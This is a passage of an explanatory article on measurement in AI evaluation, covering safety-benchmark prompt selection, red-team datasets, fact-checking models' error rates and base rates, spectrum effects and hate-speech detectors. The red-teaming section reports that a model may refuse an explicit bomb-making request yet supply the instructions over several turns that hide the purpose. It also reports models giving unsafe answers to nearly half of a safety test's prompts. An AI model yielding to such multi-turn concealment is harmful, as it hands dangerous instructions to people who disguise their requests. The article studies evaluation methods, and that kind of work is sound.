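separability = s × (1 − s)

Here s is the share of models that respond acceptably. The score is highest, at 0.25, when half the models fail, and it is zero when all or none of them fail. Separability has the largest weight in the final selection, which also favours prompts that differ from one another and from existing tests.

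The frequencies in AIAAIC therefore have very little effect on the mix of prompts in the set. If the repository listed a hundred voice-cloning scams and one case of stalking, the set would not contain a hundred times as many prompts about scams, because the model chooses the categories and the software excludes those already explored. The repository contributes examples of harm, but even these influence the prompts only loosely. Of three safety prompts that Deniz and colleagues drew at random for illustration, two are about digital piracy, which rarely makes headlines. The frequencies in ordinary use have no effect on the set, because every prompt is meant to be one that a model should refuse or handle with care, and a prompt that all models handle well is unlikely to be selected.

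This suits the purpose of the benchmark, which is to rank models. With the selected prompts, 94% of model pairs had scores more than one percentage point apart, compared with 85% for prompts chosen at random from the same candidates. Rankings were also very similar across three independently generated versions of the set. The failure rates need more caution. Llama 3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 48.3% of the prompts. That is a good reason to prefer another model for requests like these, but it doesn't show how often the model would fail in a deployed product. The rates also depend on the judge. When Deniz and colleagues had two AI judges label the same answers, one rated 75% of them safe on average and the other 96%, although the judges ranked the models in almost the same order.

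### Who writes red-team attacks?

Red-team logs contain the actual prompts, so nobody has to reconstruct them from a news story, but the people who write those prompts are trying to make a model fail. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had created or reused red-team datasets. Fifteen were PhD students, all had a background in computer science, and only three of the 16 invited industry practitioners agreed to take part. The interviews are therefore better evidence about public datasets than about the private work of AI companies.

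Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts for ones that break the model. They judged their work by the share of attacks that succeeded and how much of the space they covered. Someone with these goals has no reason to record how a model handles a request for a recipe. The search can also miss failures, because nineteen of the interviewees studied only single messages. One who studied longer conversations found that a model may refuse an explicit request for bomb-making instructions and then provide them over several turns that conceal the purpose.

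Other choices reflect the interests of whoever builds the set. One interviewee concentrated on illegal activities because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, building a test about social stigmas, kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Some datasets come from competitions, including a series in which one event produced more than two million interactions. The organisers gave contestants scenarios and constraints, so the mix of attacks partly reflects those rules.

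Ten interviewees reused existing datasets, sometimes because few others were available and sometimes to make their results comparable with earlier papers. As a result, choices made in old datasets continue to affect new evaluations. Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset, which Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list as about 38,000 human-generated items, is an early example. In 2026, Deniz and colleagues compared their own results with two safety leaderboards, both of which still included an Anthropic red-team test.

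Reusing prompts also fills logs with near-copies. Interviewees complained that many prompts in two popular datasets, AdvBench and BeaverTails, were rewordings of the same harmful request. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 prompts in a log are versions of one trick that always works. A developer who blocks the trick will cut the measured failure rate by 30 percentage points, however often users try it. The log would also provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent attacks, because the 300 versions tend to succeed or fail together.

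The last step in building a red-team dataset is often to discard the attacks that failed. One interviewee started with conversations between people and a chatbot, used an automatic classifier to find the adversarial prompts, and then kept only those whose replies a second classifier, Llama Guard, labelled harmful. The filtered set cannot be used to estimate how often such prompts succeed, though the original conversations might have been. Researchers have also directly measured how far red-team prompts differ from user traffic before such filtering.

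### What happens when only the failures are kept?

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, and interviewees told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about attacks that worked once but not on later attempts. A log that records only successful attacks therefore mixes real weaknesses with chance failures.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 prompts that fairly samples what users type, the model fails half the time on 100 prompts and 0.5% of the time on the other 9,900. One run through the pool produces about 50 failures from the first group and 49.5 from the second, for a total of 99.5 and a failure rate of about 1%.

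If the log keeps only the prompts the model failed, it shows a failure rate of 100%. When the same model answers those prompts again, it will fail on about 25 of the 50 weak spots and 0.25 of the 49.5 unlucky prompts, a failure rate of 25.25 / 99.5, or about 25%. A new model with the same behaviour would therefore seem to have eliminated three quarters of its predecessor's failures, although its measured failure rate would still be about 25 times its rate in use.

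The general rule follows from the chance p that the model fails on a given prompt. A prompt enters the log with probability p and, once there, fails again with probability p, so it does both with probability p². Averaging over the pool gives:

failure rate on rerun = mean of p² / mean of p = mean of p + (variance of p / mean of p)

The gap between the failure rates in the rerun and in ordinary use depends on how unevenly failures are spread across prompts. If every prompt has the same 2% chance of failure, as in the earlier example of 10,000 equally hard questions, the variance is zero and the rerun gives a failure rate of 2%. If some prompts always fail and the rest never do, the rerun gives 100%.

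The rule for keeping prompts matters too. The table applies four rules to the same pool and the same model.

| Prompts kept | Number kept | Failure rate when the model answers again |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Those that failed at least once in ten tries | 584 | 9.0% |
| Those that failed on a single try | 100 | 25.4% |
| Those that failed on both of two tries | 25 | 49.5% |

A persistent attacker who saves every attack that ever worked collects many flukes. If the attacker keeps only confirmed attacks, the log contains mostly real weaknesses, which are more useful for repairing the model but give a failure rate even further from the 1% that users experience. The failure rates in two logs of the same model can therefore differ fivefold because of a filtering rule that their documentation may not mention.

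Running the old model again is fairer than relying on its record, but the old model is still at a disadvantage. Suppose a rival also fails on 1% of the pool, but its 100 weak spots are unrelated to the old model's. On the filtered prompts, the rival will fail about 1% of the time and the old model 25%, although users would find them equally reliable. The gap arises because the prompts were selected for the old model's failures. Related models probably share many weaknesses, so a successor's failure rate should usually fall between these two. OpenAI's challenging prompts have the same problem because they also come from earlier models' failures.

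Mistaken labels make the filtered set even harder to interpret. If a judge catches every real failure in the pool but also flags 1% of the acceptable answers, it will add 99 false alarms to the 99.5 real failures. The model would then have handled about half of the logged prompts properly. People also disagree about some labels. One interviewee pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional steps that would not work, and practitioners were unsure whether to count this as a successful attack.

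## Does accuracy on fact-checked claims carry over to ordinary claims?

The worked example used invented error rates for its fact-checking model. Researchers have measured the error rates of real models, and many are much better at recognising one class of claim than the other, so their accuracy on an archive is a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary claims. Many also decline to judge some claims, which changes the set of claims on which they are scored.

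### A judge for 2.6 million posts

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied whether being corrected by a Community Note reduces how much misleading material people on X post afterwards, in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. They had 2.57 million posts to judge, so they used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, without web search. The model scored each post from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading), and the researchers used a cut-off of 0.86 to class posts as misleading.

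They tested this judge on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated between September 2022 and July 2024, 1,958 as false or mostly false and 201 as true or mostly true. The judge correctly classified 92.3% of the false group but only 52.2% of the true group, so it wrongly flagged nearly half of the true claims. The full-sized GPT-5.4, with its own cut-off, correctly classified 90.8% of the false group and 65.7% of the true group.

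The table shows how the two models would score, given these rates, on PolitiFact's mix of claims and on a stream in which 10% of claims are false. The 10% figure is illustrative, and the second column assumes the error rates stay the same.

| | PolitiFact claims (91% false) | Stream with 10% false |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini | 88.6% | 56.2% |
| Accuracy of GPT-5.4 | 88.5% | 68.2% |
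| Accuracy of always answering "false" | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Precision of GPT-5.4 mini | 95.0% | 17.7% |
| Precision of GPT-5.4 | 96.3% | 22.7% |

On PolitiFact's claims, both models are less accurate than a rule that always answers "false". The two models also look equally accurate there, although the larger one would be 12 points more accurate on the stream. An evaluator who chose between them by archive accuracy would have no reason to pay for the larger one. Chuai and colleagues avoided this mistake because they reported the two recognition rates separately and chose the smaller model for its lower cost.

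GPT-5.4 mini's "true" verdicts would be more reliable on the stream than on PolitiFact claims, while its flags would be less reliable. Only 41% of the PolitiFact claims it rated true were true, but on the stream 98% would be. A publisher could therefore use it to set aside about half of all claims as probably true, but not to decide which claims to label false.

The cut-off partly determines how the errors divide between true claims flagged and false claims missed. Chuai and colleagues placed it just below the average score of mostly false claims, so the model caught nearly all the false ones. A higher cut-off would flag fewer true claims but miss more false ones. That would probably lower accuracy on the archive and raise it on the stream, so a cut-off that suits one may not suit the other. The instructions may also have pushed scores up, because they list presenting "an unverified claim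 as a fact" as a sign of misinformation, and a model without web search cannot verify much. True and mostly true claims averaged 0.73.

The error rates were probably different on ordinary posts. Posts without a matching Community Note averaged 0.47, far below PolitiFact's true claims. Many of them presumably contained nothing doubtful, so the model probably flagged fewer than 48% of the harmless ones, and its accuracy on this stream was probably higher than 56%. Researchers would need human verdicts on a random sample of the posts to measure how much higher.

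Chuai and colleagues compared the model with student annotators on 200 other posts, of which 109 were false. The model's macro F1 (the average across both classes of a score combining precision and recall) was 0.728. With its PolitiFact error rates, it would score 0.72 on that mix, which is some evidence that those rates carry over. But many other pairs of error rates would produce the same figure, and the average scores of both the true and the false posts were lower than in the archive.

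Chuai and colleagues treat the flagged posts as "model-classified content" rather than verified misinformation, and they compare corrected users with similar uncorrected ones. A constant false-alarm rate mostly cancels out in this comparison, but the classifier's errors still make real changes look smaller. At the PolitiFact error rates, a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of misleading posts would appear as a fall of about 4.5 points. Their finding of no detectable improvement is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of posts.

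### Results by verdict

A larger study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models, all now old, on 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024, using PolitiFact's full rating scale. The scale runs from "True" through "Half True" to "Pants on Fire", the label for ridiculous falsehoods. Without web search or other help, OpenAI's o1 matched PolitiFact's rating for 42% of claims and GPT-4o for 27%. Always answering "False" would have matched 31% of the ratings.

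The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, labelled roughly 70% of all claims "Mostly False", so it matched 78% of PolitiFact's mostly false ratings but only 12% of the false ones and almost none of the true ones. It would have looked like a competent fact-checker on an archive containing only mostly false claims.

The mix of ratings also varies between samples of the same archive. PolitiFact rated 25% of the claims that DeVerna and colleagues used as true or mostly true, compared with 9% of the more recent claims that Chuai and colleagues used. The newer set did not include half-true claims, and when these are removed from the older set, 70% of the remaining claims are false. A judge with GPT-5.4 mini's error rates would score 80% on those remaining claims and 89% on the newer set, so two teams could test the same model and report different figures for "accuracy on PolitiFact claims."

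DeVerna and colleagues got their best result from a version of GPT-4o that could search the web and was given summaries of six PolitiFact articles. It matched PolitiFact's rating for 92% of claims. For five of the six ratings, it was right at least 93% of the time, with no sign of leaning towards true or false. For the sixth, "Pants on Fire", it was right 64% of the time.

However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and in 98% of cases the six summaries included the one for the claim being tested. The model mostly had to find that summary and copy its rating. DeVerna and colleagues reasonably conclude that a good collection of fact checks would make a chatbot more reliable, and it would help whenever a user repeats a claim that someone has already checked. Most ordinary claims have no fact check, so the 92% does not apply to them.

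Web search raises the same problem less visibly. With search alone, GPT-4o's accuracy was 77%, and 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Testing a search-enabled model on a public archive therefore partly measures whether it can look up the published answer. Blocking the fact-checkers' websites, or limiting the search to pages from before the fact check, would better show how the model handles unchecked claims.

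### Claims that get no verdict

Evaluators often let a model decline to judge a claim, and they usually leave declined claims out of the accuracy figure. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), five models judged 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages as true or false, or answered "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. It judged only 57% of them, so the 73.3% must be a share of the claims it judged. The last two columns of the table convert the published figures into shares of all claims, assuming that accuracy was calculated the same way for every model.

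| Model | Accuracy on judged claims | No verdict | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.4% | 16.6% | 57.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 10.4% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 25.6% | 40.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 36.7% | 33.8% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o ranks first in accuracy on the claims it judged, but third in the share of all claims it got right, behind the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also made the fewest errors. Which ranking matters depends on what happens to the claims a model declines to judge. If a human fact-checker takes them over, GPT-4o may be the best choice, but a reader who wanted an answer would have done better with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If GPT-4o had been forced to judge every claim, its accuracy could have been anywhere between 42% and 85%, depending on how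 it did on the claims it had declined.

The share of claims declined also varies with the claims. GPT-4o declined 51.6% of a newer set, from August 2024 to February 2025. That set included 1,970 claims about events after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o judged 917 of them and got 83.5% of those right, a higher accuracy than in the main test. Counting the claims it declined, it got only 39% of the 1,970 right.

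Abstention can change the base rate of the scored set, because a model may decline to judge claims of one class more often than the other. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o write news stories that contained errors, then extracted 697 checkable claims. The model judged the claims, and people checked its verdicts. The table counts a correct verdict as right even if the reasoning was faulty, and percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

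| GPT-4o's verdicts | Claims | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims, no search | 165 | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| False claims, no search | 532 | 39% | 5% | 56% |
| True claims, with search | 165 | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| False claims, with search | 532 | 72% | 13% | 16% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that models are better at assessing true claims than false ones, and suggest that true claims are more common in training data. Without search, GPT-4o correctly judged a far larger share of true claims than false ones, but mainly because it declined to give a verdict on more than half of the false ones. When it gave a verdict, the gap was much smaller, with about 97% of true claims and 88% of false ones judged correctly.

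False claims made up 76% of the full set but only 62% of the claims that GPT-4o judged without search. It was right about 91% of the claims it judged, but only half of all claims. When the researchers added search results, its accuracy on judged claims fell to 84%, while the share of all claims it got right rose to 71%. A reader who saw only the accuracy on judged claims would conclude that search had made the model worse.

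The choice is less clear when 10% of claims are false. At these rates, search would raise the share of false claims that GPT-4o catches from 39% to 72%, but lower the share of its flags that are correct from 64% to 35%. The 64% depends on just four true claims that the model wrongly called false, so the real figure could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%.

Models should sometimes decline to rate a claim because it can't be verified, but archives hold few such claims, and Saju and colleagues filtered out more of them before their test. DeVerna and colleagues tried to assess abstention by checking whether models answered "Not enough information" when the summaries they were given didn't include the article about the claim. The article was included for 97% of claims, so a model that never declined would have scored 97%. The tested models also scored high on this measure, but they often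 gave a rating when the article was missing.

### Which way do models lean?

GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards "false" on PolitiFact's claims, while GPT-4o without search leaned towards "true" on claims from invented news stories. Both the model and the task differ, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Lie detection experiments come closer to separating these effects because they keep the model fixed and change the task or the instructions. However, they test whether a model can detect lies from a person's words, which isn't the same as checking facts, so their error rates should not be applied to fact-checking.

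*Reasoning Isn't Enough* tested models on 200 hotel reviews, half truthful and half deceptive, using three prompts. Averaged over the prompts, GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of the truthful reviews and 16% of the deceptive ones. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 7% of the deceptive reviews when the prompt was neutral, 8% when it raised the possibility of deception more directly, and 32% when it also revealed that half of the reviews were deceptive. OpenAI's o3, from the same release, caught between 59% and 75%.

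Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned towards judging reviews truthful with the neutral prompt, and towards judging them deceptive with the prompt that raised the possibility of deception. The published figures imply that it correctly classified 86% of truthful and 53% of deceptive reviews with the first prompt, and about 39% and 81% with the second. The second prompt would therefore have raised accuracy from 56% to 76% if 90% of the reviews had been deceptive, but lowered it from 83% to 43% if only 10% had been. An evaluator who tuned the prompt on an archive of mostly false claims would have chosen the less accurate one for ordinary use, where falsehoods are rarer.

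A change of subject can have a similar effect. Markowitz and Levine ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, varying the kind of communication and the share of lies, among other things. The model judged 71.7% of statements about people's feelings towards their friends to be true, but judged that more than three quarters of people questioned about cheating were lying. In interviews where human judges are right more than 70% of the time, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% once the mix of lies and truths reflected real life. The linear rule predicts this drop for a judge that suspects nearly everyone when most people are honest.

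Evaluators therefore can't measure a model's lean once and correct for it everywhere. They need both error rates for the particular task, prompt and model version. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these studies, and the figures for the older ones are better evidence that leans vary than of how any current model behaves.

### Balancing the classes by discarding false claims

A common remedy is to discard false claims until the two classes are the same size. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, started with 60,000 English-language claims, 90% of them false. For each year from 2013 to 2023, they drew 25 true and 25 false claims. For 2024, they wanted a larger sample to test models on claims made after the models were trained, but they could find only 30 true claims, alongside 470 false ones.

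Balancing stops a model from scoring well by answering "false" to everything, which now gets only 50%. It also exposes weaknesses on true claims that would hardly affect the overall score on the original archive. Fontana and colleagues found that language models struggled to confirm true claims and did worse at this than RoBERTa, a smaller, older model the team had trained for the task.

True verdicts have become rarer, so the true claims in an unbalanced archive are older on average than the false ones. A model with more information about older events might then seem better at identifying true claims than it is. By sampling equally within each year, Fontana and colleagues also avoid this problem for the years up to 2023.

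But discarding false claims doesn't increase the number of true ones. If Chuai and colleagues had balanced their PolitiFact set this way, they would have discarded 1,757 false claims and kept the same 201 true ones. The margin of error on the share of false claims recognised would have grown from about 1 percentage point to 4, while the margin for true claims would have stayed at about 7. They could get the same balanced accuracy, 72%, by averaging the recognition rates for true and false claims in the full set. Discarding does save money when each claim is expensive to run, which is a fair reason to do it in a study that tries many models and prompts.

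A single year may contain very few true claims. If a model recognised 24 of Fontana and colleagues' 30 true claims from 2024, its real rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The 2024 claims are also 94% false, so raw accuracy on them isn't comparable with raw accuracy on the earlier, balanced years. A judge with GPT-5.4 mini's error rates would score 72% on the earlier years and 90% on 2024, so it would seem to do better on claims it had never seen.

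The same effect may partly explain a surprising result from Saju and colleagues. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 66% accurate on claims from before its training data ended and 80% accurate on later ones. Saju and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model afterwards, or that it relied on style and plausibility more than knowledge. A growing share of false claims would also raise the score of a model that tends to answer "false". Saju and colleagues do not report error rates by class, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

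Accuracy on a balanced set also doesn't show whether a model favours calling reviews truthful or deceptive. When the prompt raised the possibility of deception, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same accuracy on the balanced hotel reviews, 61.0% and 59.5%. But R1 recognised 80% of truthful reviews and 42% of deceptive ones, and Claude did roughly the reverse. If one review in ten were deceptive, R1 would be right 76% of the time and Claude 43%; if nine in ten were, the figures would be 46% and 76%.

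Choosing a 50% base rate means choosing which claims the test set should represent. That rate roughly fits the posts that people ask Grok about, but probably not everything people post. GPT-5.4 mini's precision would be 66% on a balanced set, but 18% on a stream where one claim in ten is false. The labels also affect the result. Fontana and colleagues counted claims that mixed truth and falsehood as false, along with those rated "unproven", so a model that called a half-true claim true was marked wrong. The true claims that remain after balancing are still ones that a fact-checker thought worth investigating, which may make them harder to recognise as true than everyday true statements.

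## Does curation also change how hard each case is?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in ordinary use as on the archive, and that only the base rate changes. They give the wrong answer if sensitivity and specificity also change because the archive's cases are easier, harder or different in kind, which is called a spectrum effect. Medical researchers have known about this problem for almost fifty years and have measured how large the error can be.

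### Clear cases and healthy controls

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that studies can misrepresent how a medical test performs in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Others later called this problem "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because the test really does perform differently in different groups.

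The effect arises because many diseases are a matter of degree and all tests make errors. For example, someone has diabetes if their fasting blood glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. A slightly inaccurate test will almost never misclassify a person whose true level is 12, but it will often misclassify someone at 7.1. Its error rates therefore depend on how many of the people tested are near the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had a disease. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% in the population with many people near the cut-off, compared with 98% and 99% in the one where the ill and the healthy formed well-separated groups. The base rate was the same in both, so it could not have caused the difference.

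Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in the medical journal *JAMA*, measured the effect in 184 published studies of 218 tests. Some studies had compared patients known to have a disease with a separate group of controls, while others had tested an ordinary clinical population. The researchers summarised each test's performance with its diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = [Se / (1 − Se)] × [Sp / (1 − Sp)]

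This ratio was 3.0 times as high in the studies with separate controls (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For the fact-checking model in the worked example, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the ratio is 9 × 4 = 36. If the archive had inflated it threefold, the ratio for ordinary claims would be 12, which could mean a sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 70%. At a base rate of 5%, the model's precision would then be 13% instead of the 19% calculated earlier.

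In *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain that diagnostic accuracy studies tend to recruit "the sickest of the sick", which raises sensitivity, and the "healthiest of the healthy", which raises specificity. They add that developers still typically use this design for the initial validation of medical AI because it is convenient.

The size of the inflation is uncertain. A later analysis of 31 meta-analyses estimated it as a factor of 4.9, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, and only five of the studies covered compared severe cases with healthy controls. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a meta-analysis of AI systems that detect dying bone in the hip, is an exception to the pattern. It found a diagnostic odds ratio of 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies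 whose controls had other diseases. The two groups of studies tested different systems, so the choice of controls may not explain the gap.

Selection can also make a test look worse. In the analysis of 31 meta-analyses, the diagnostic odds ratio was about half as high when researchers recruited patients referred for the test as when they recruited everyone with certain symptoms. One likely reason is that doctors treat obvious cases without testing them and never refer people who are clearly well, so the hard cases remain.

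Fact-check archives resemble a referral clinic in this respect, at least for true claims. Somebody doubted each of these claims, so a judge will probably find them harder than everyday true statements. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.4 mini gave PolitiFact's true claims a higher average score for being misleading than ordinary posts. Testing on an archive would therefore tend to underestimate specificity. A dataset that combined claims fact-checkers had rated false with true sentences from an encyclopedia would be closer to a study with healthy controls, and would tend to overestimate specificity.

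Fact-checkers drop some investigations that turn out to be inconclusive, which removes borderline cases from the false side. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of heart scans in which measured performance depended on how researchers handled unreadable scans. The area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.93 when they counted those scans as errors and between 0.96 and 0.99 with more lenient treatments, such as leaving them out.

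### Hate speech in random tweets

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares curated hate speech collections with a random sample of tweets. The team took the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, removed retweets, and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful (attacking people for belonging to a group), offensive (containing insults or swearing but no such attack) or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful, with rates ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

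The researchers then ran publicly available detectors on the random tweets, existing academic datasets, and functional tests, which are collections of short cases that test known difficulties. They scored each detector by its average precision. This is the average of the precision at each truly hateful post when all the posts are ranked from most to least hateful according to the detector. The mean score was 87.2% on the functional tests, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

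Part of this fall comes simply from the lower share of hateful posts. A detector that scored posts at random would have an average precision equal to that share, which is 0.7% for these tweets but 33% for a dataset in which a third of posts are hateful. Suppose that, at some cut-off, a detector is right about 80% of the posts it flags in that dataset. A flag then multiplies the odds that a post is hateful by eight. With the same error rates, the detector would have a precision of only 5% in a stream where 0.7% of posts are hateful. The fall from 40% to 9.4% is therefore not enough to show that random tweets are harder to classify.

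The ranking of the detectors is better evidence. The table shows the average precision of the four ready-made Spanish detectors that Tonneau and colleagues used without training them on their own data. Perspective is a commercial-grade system for detecting toxic language, and the other three are open-source models.

| Detector | Academic datasets | Functional tests | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
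| RoBERTuito | 72.6% | 87.0% | 8.2% |
| DehateBERT | 60.3% | 78.2% | 3.3% |
| Chilean Spanish model | 54.9% | 82.3% | 11.6% |
| Perspective | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |

Perspective ranked last on the academic datasets and first on the random tweets. A change of base rate alone is unlikely to explain this. If two detectors catch the same share of hateful posts, the one with fewer false alarms has higher precision at every base rate. Their average precision can still change order if each detector is better over part of the range, but so large a reversal suggests that the posts themselves were different. The open-source models may also have trained on some of the academic data, which would have raised their scores there.

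The detectors' false alarms show one way the posts differed. Offensive tweets made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best detector ranked highest in each sample. They were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, but even at 19 times the average rate of hate, they would be only about 13% of all tweets. The detectors were clearly mistaking insults and swearing for hate. Other false alarms quoted hateful remarks without endorsing them.

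A detector's specificity therefore depends on what share of the harmless tweets are offensive. Suppose a detector flags 60% of hateful tweets, 10% of offensive ones and 0.2% of neutral ones, and that a sample of 20,000 contains 140 hateful and 980 offensive tweets. It will flag 84 hateful, 98 offensive and 38 neutral tweets, for a precision of 38%. The next table shows the precision an evaluator would have predicted from the specificity in two differently curated archives, after correctly adjusting for the base rate.

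| Harmless posts used to measure specificity | Specificity | Predicted precision on random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| All neutral | 99.8% | 68% |
| Half neutral, half offensive | 94.9% | 8% |
| The actual mix | 99.3% | 38% |

The random tweets and academic datasets also contained different kinds of hate. Political hate was more common in the random tweets for two thirds of the languages and countries, and made up 66% of all hate in German. In 10 of the 12 samples, it was also over-represented among the hateful tweets that detectors missed. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets more closely matched those in the random tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance. With only 12 samples, this cannot prove that the mismatch caused the errors. Tonneau and colleagues also found that human labellers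 were more likely to have disagreed on the missed tweets, as one would expect if errors cluster near the cut-off.

To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best detectors, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets. At the average base rate, only about one in 18 of the reviewed tweets would be hateful. The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and the two general-purpose language models in the study were small, so current systems may do much better. The random samples contained few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, which makes the scores for individual samples imprecise.

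### When the wording gives away the label

Curation can also make cases easier by accidentally introducing shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature, such as a name or a date, that predicts the label within a collection but has nothing to do with whether a claim is true. A detector that learns shortcuts will score well on the archive even if the classes are balanced.

In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025) collected 75 datasets and looked for shortcuts in those with suitable text or dates. They trained a simple classifier whose only input was which of a dataset's 40 most frequent words appeared in each item. Without any way to check facts, it should have done little better than guessing, but it did much better on six datasets of claims and six of longer texts. In one of them, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mentioned politicians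 other than Donald Trump were labelled false. Tweets containing "vaccines" or "pfizer" were consistently labelled false, while those containing "marijuana" or "wealth" were always labelled true.

Dates can have the same effect if researchers collect true and false items at different times. In two popular datasets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, Thibault and colleagues could predict the labels well from the first three digits of a tweet's ID, which show roughly when it was posted. Most of the datasets don't include dates, so they are hard to check for this problem.

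Collections of fact checks don't always contain shortcuts. LIAR, a dataset of PolitiFact statements, passed the keyword test, but a classifier limited to 40 words would miss subtler cues such as tone.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested how readily detectors use such cues. They had a language model rewrite true and false items in different styles, for example with simple or complex words. In the training data, one style went with true items and the other with false ones, and in the test data the pairing was reversed. When the styles differed in word choice, the average accuracy of DeBERTa, a small language model with a trained classifier on top, fell from 80.2% to 6.4% across 16 datasets. Guessing would have scored around 50%, so DeBERTa was evidently classifying items by their style.

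Scores barely changed for language models that Wan and colleagues prompted without training them on the datasets. Llama 3 fell from 58.8% to 56.9% and Mistral rose from 53.9% to 54.3%, although both started far below DeBERTa. Evaluators should therefore worry most about shortcuts when a detector was trained on the same archive or one built the same way. The experiment also exaggerates the usual danger because it reversed the pairing completely, whereas true and false items in the original datasets were mostly similar in sentiment and style.

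Archives can also make claims harder to assess by removing their context. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. In ordinary use, the surrounding conversation might have identified the senator. Eight human experts and an AI annotator examined claims from 29 datasets, and all nine judged that at least half could not be assessed without a web search. Even with a search, most of the datasets fell short of the researchers' standard that 75% of claims should be assessable. A judge that is right about 90% of assessable claims and guesses on the rest will be 70% accurate on a balanced set where half the claims are impossible to assess.

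### Labels can shift when positives are rare

The mix of cases can also affect the labels that evaluators use to score a judge. In an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018), people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, they began to call more of the purple ones blue. Someone who labels hateful posts might likewise start to count milder remarks as hateful after reading hundreds of harmless ones.

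However, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, notes that rarity more typically makes people less willing to report a target. Feedback after each decision can influence the direction of this effect. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that labels on a random sample are too strict or too lenient.

A small shift can matter a great deal when positives are rare. Suppose seven posts in 1,000 are hateful, and labellers mark all seven but also mark 1% of the others. They will label about 17 posts hateful, so the measured base rate will be 1.7% instead of 0.7%. A detector that catches six of the seven hateful posts and ignores the ten mislabelled ones will seem to have a sensitivity of 35%, when its real sensitivity is 86%.

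Tonneau and colleagues gave their labellers detailed guidelines and trained them on posts from existing hate speech datasets until they agreed well with one another. The labellers then worked through 20,000 tweets that contained very little hate. A majority vote of three labellers removes individual mistakes, but it would not remove a shift that affected all three in the same way.

A model that grades each answer in a separate conversation has no memory of earlier answers, so its threshold cannot drift in quite this way. The threshold might drift if the model labels many answers in one conversation. Model judges sometimes respond to a stated base rate. In the hotel review experiment described earlier, o4-mini caught far more deceptive reviews when the prompt included the fact that half were deceptive.

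Evaluators could test a grader for drift using the design of *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, in which students decided whether each of 240 statements described part of a mental illness. One group saw a third of its statements come from the "mentally ill" category throughout, while the other group's share fell in steps from that level to about 4%. A grader could label the same borderline answers at the end of two such sequences, and any consistent difference between its labels would be due to the earlier answers.

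### Separating the base rate from the spectrum effect

An evaluator can estimate how much of a change in scores comes from the spectrum effect by first calculating how much the base rate explains. This requires a labelled random sample from the target distribution. The evaluator uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the archive, together with the base rate in the sample, to predict the judge's precision and accuracy on the sample. The difference between the predicted and measured scores is the spectrum effect plus noise, including any difference in how people labelled the two sets.

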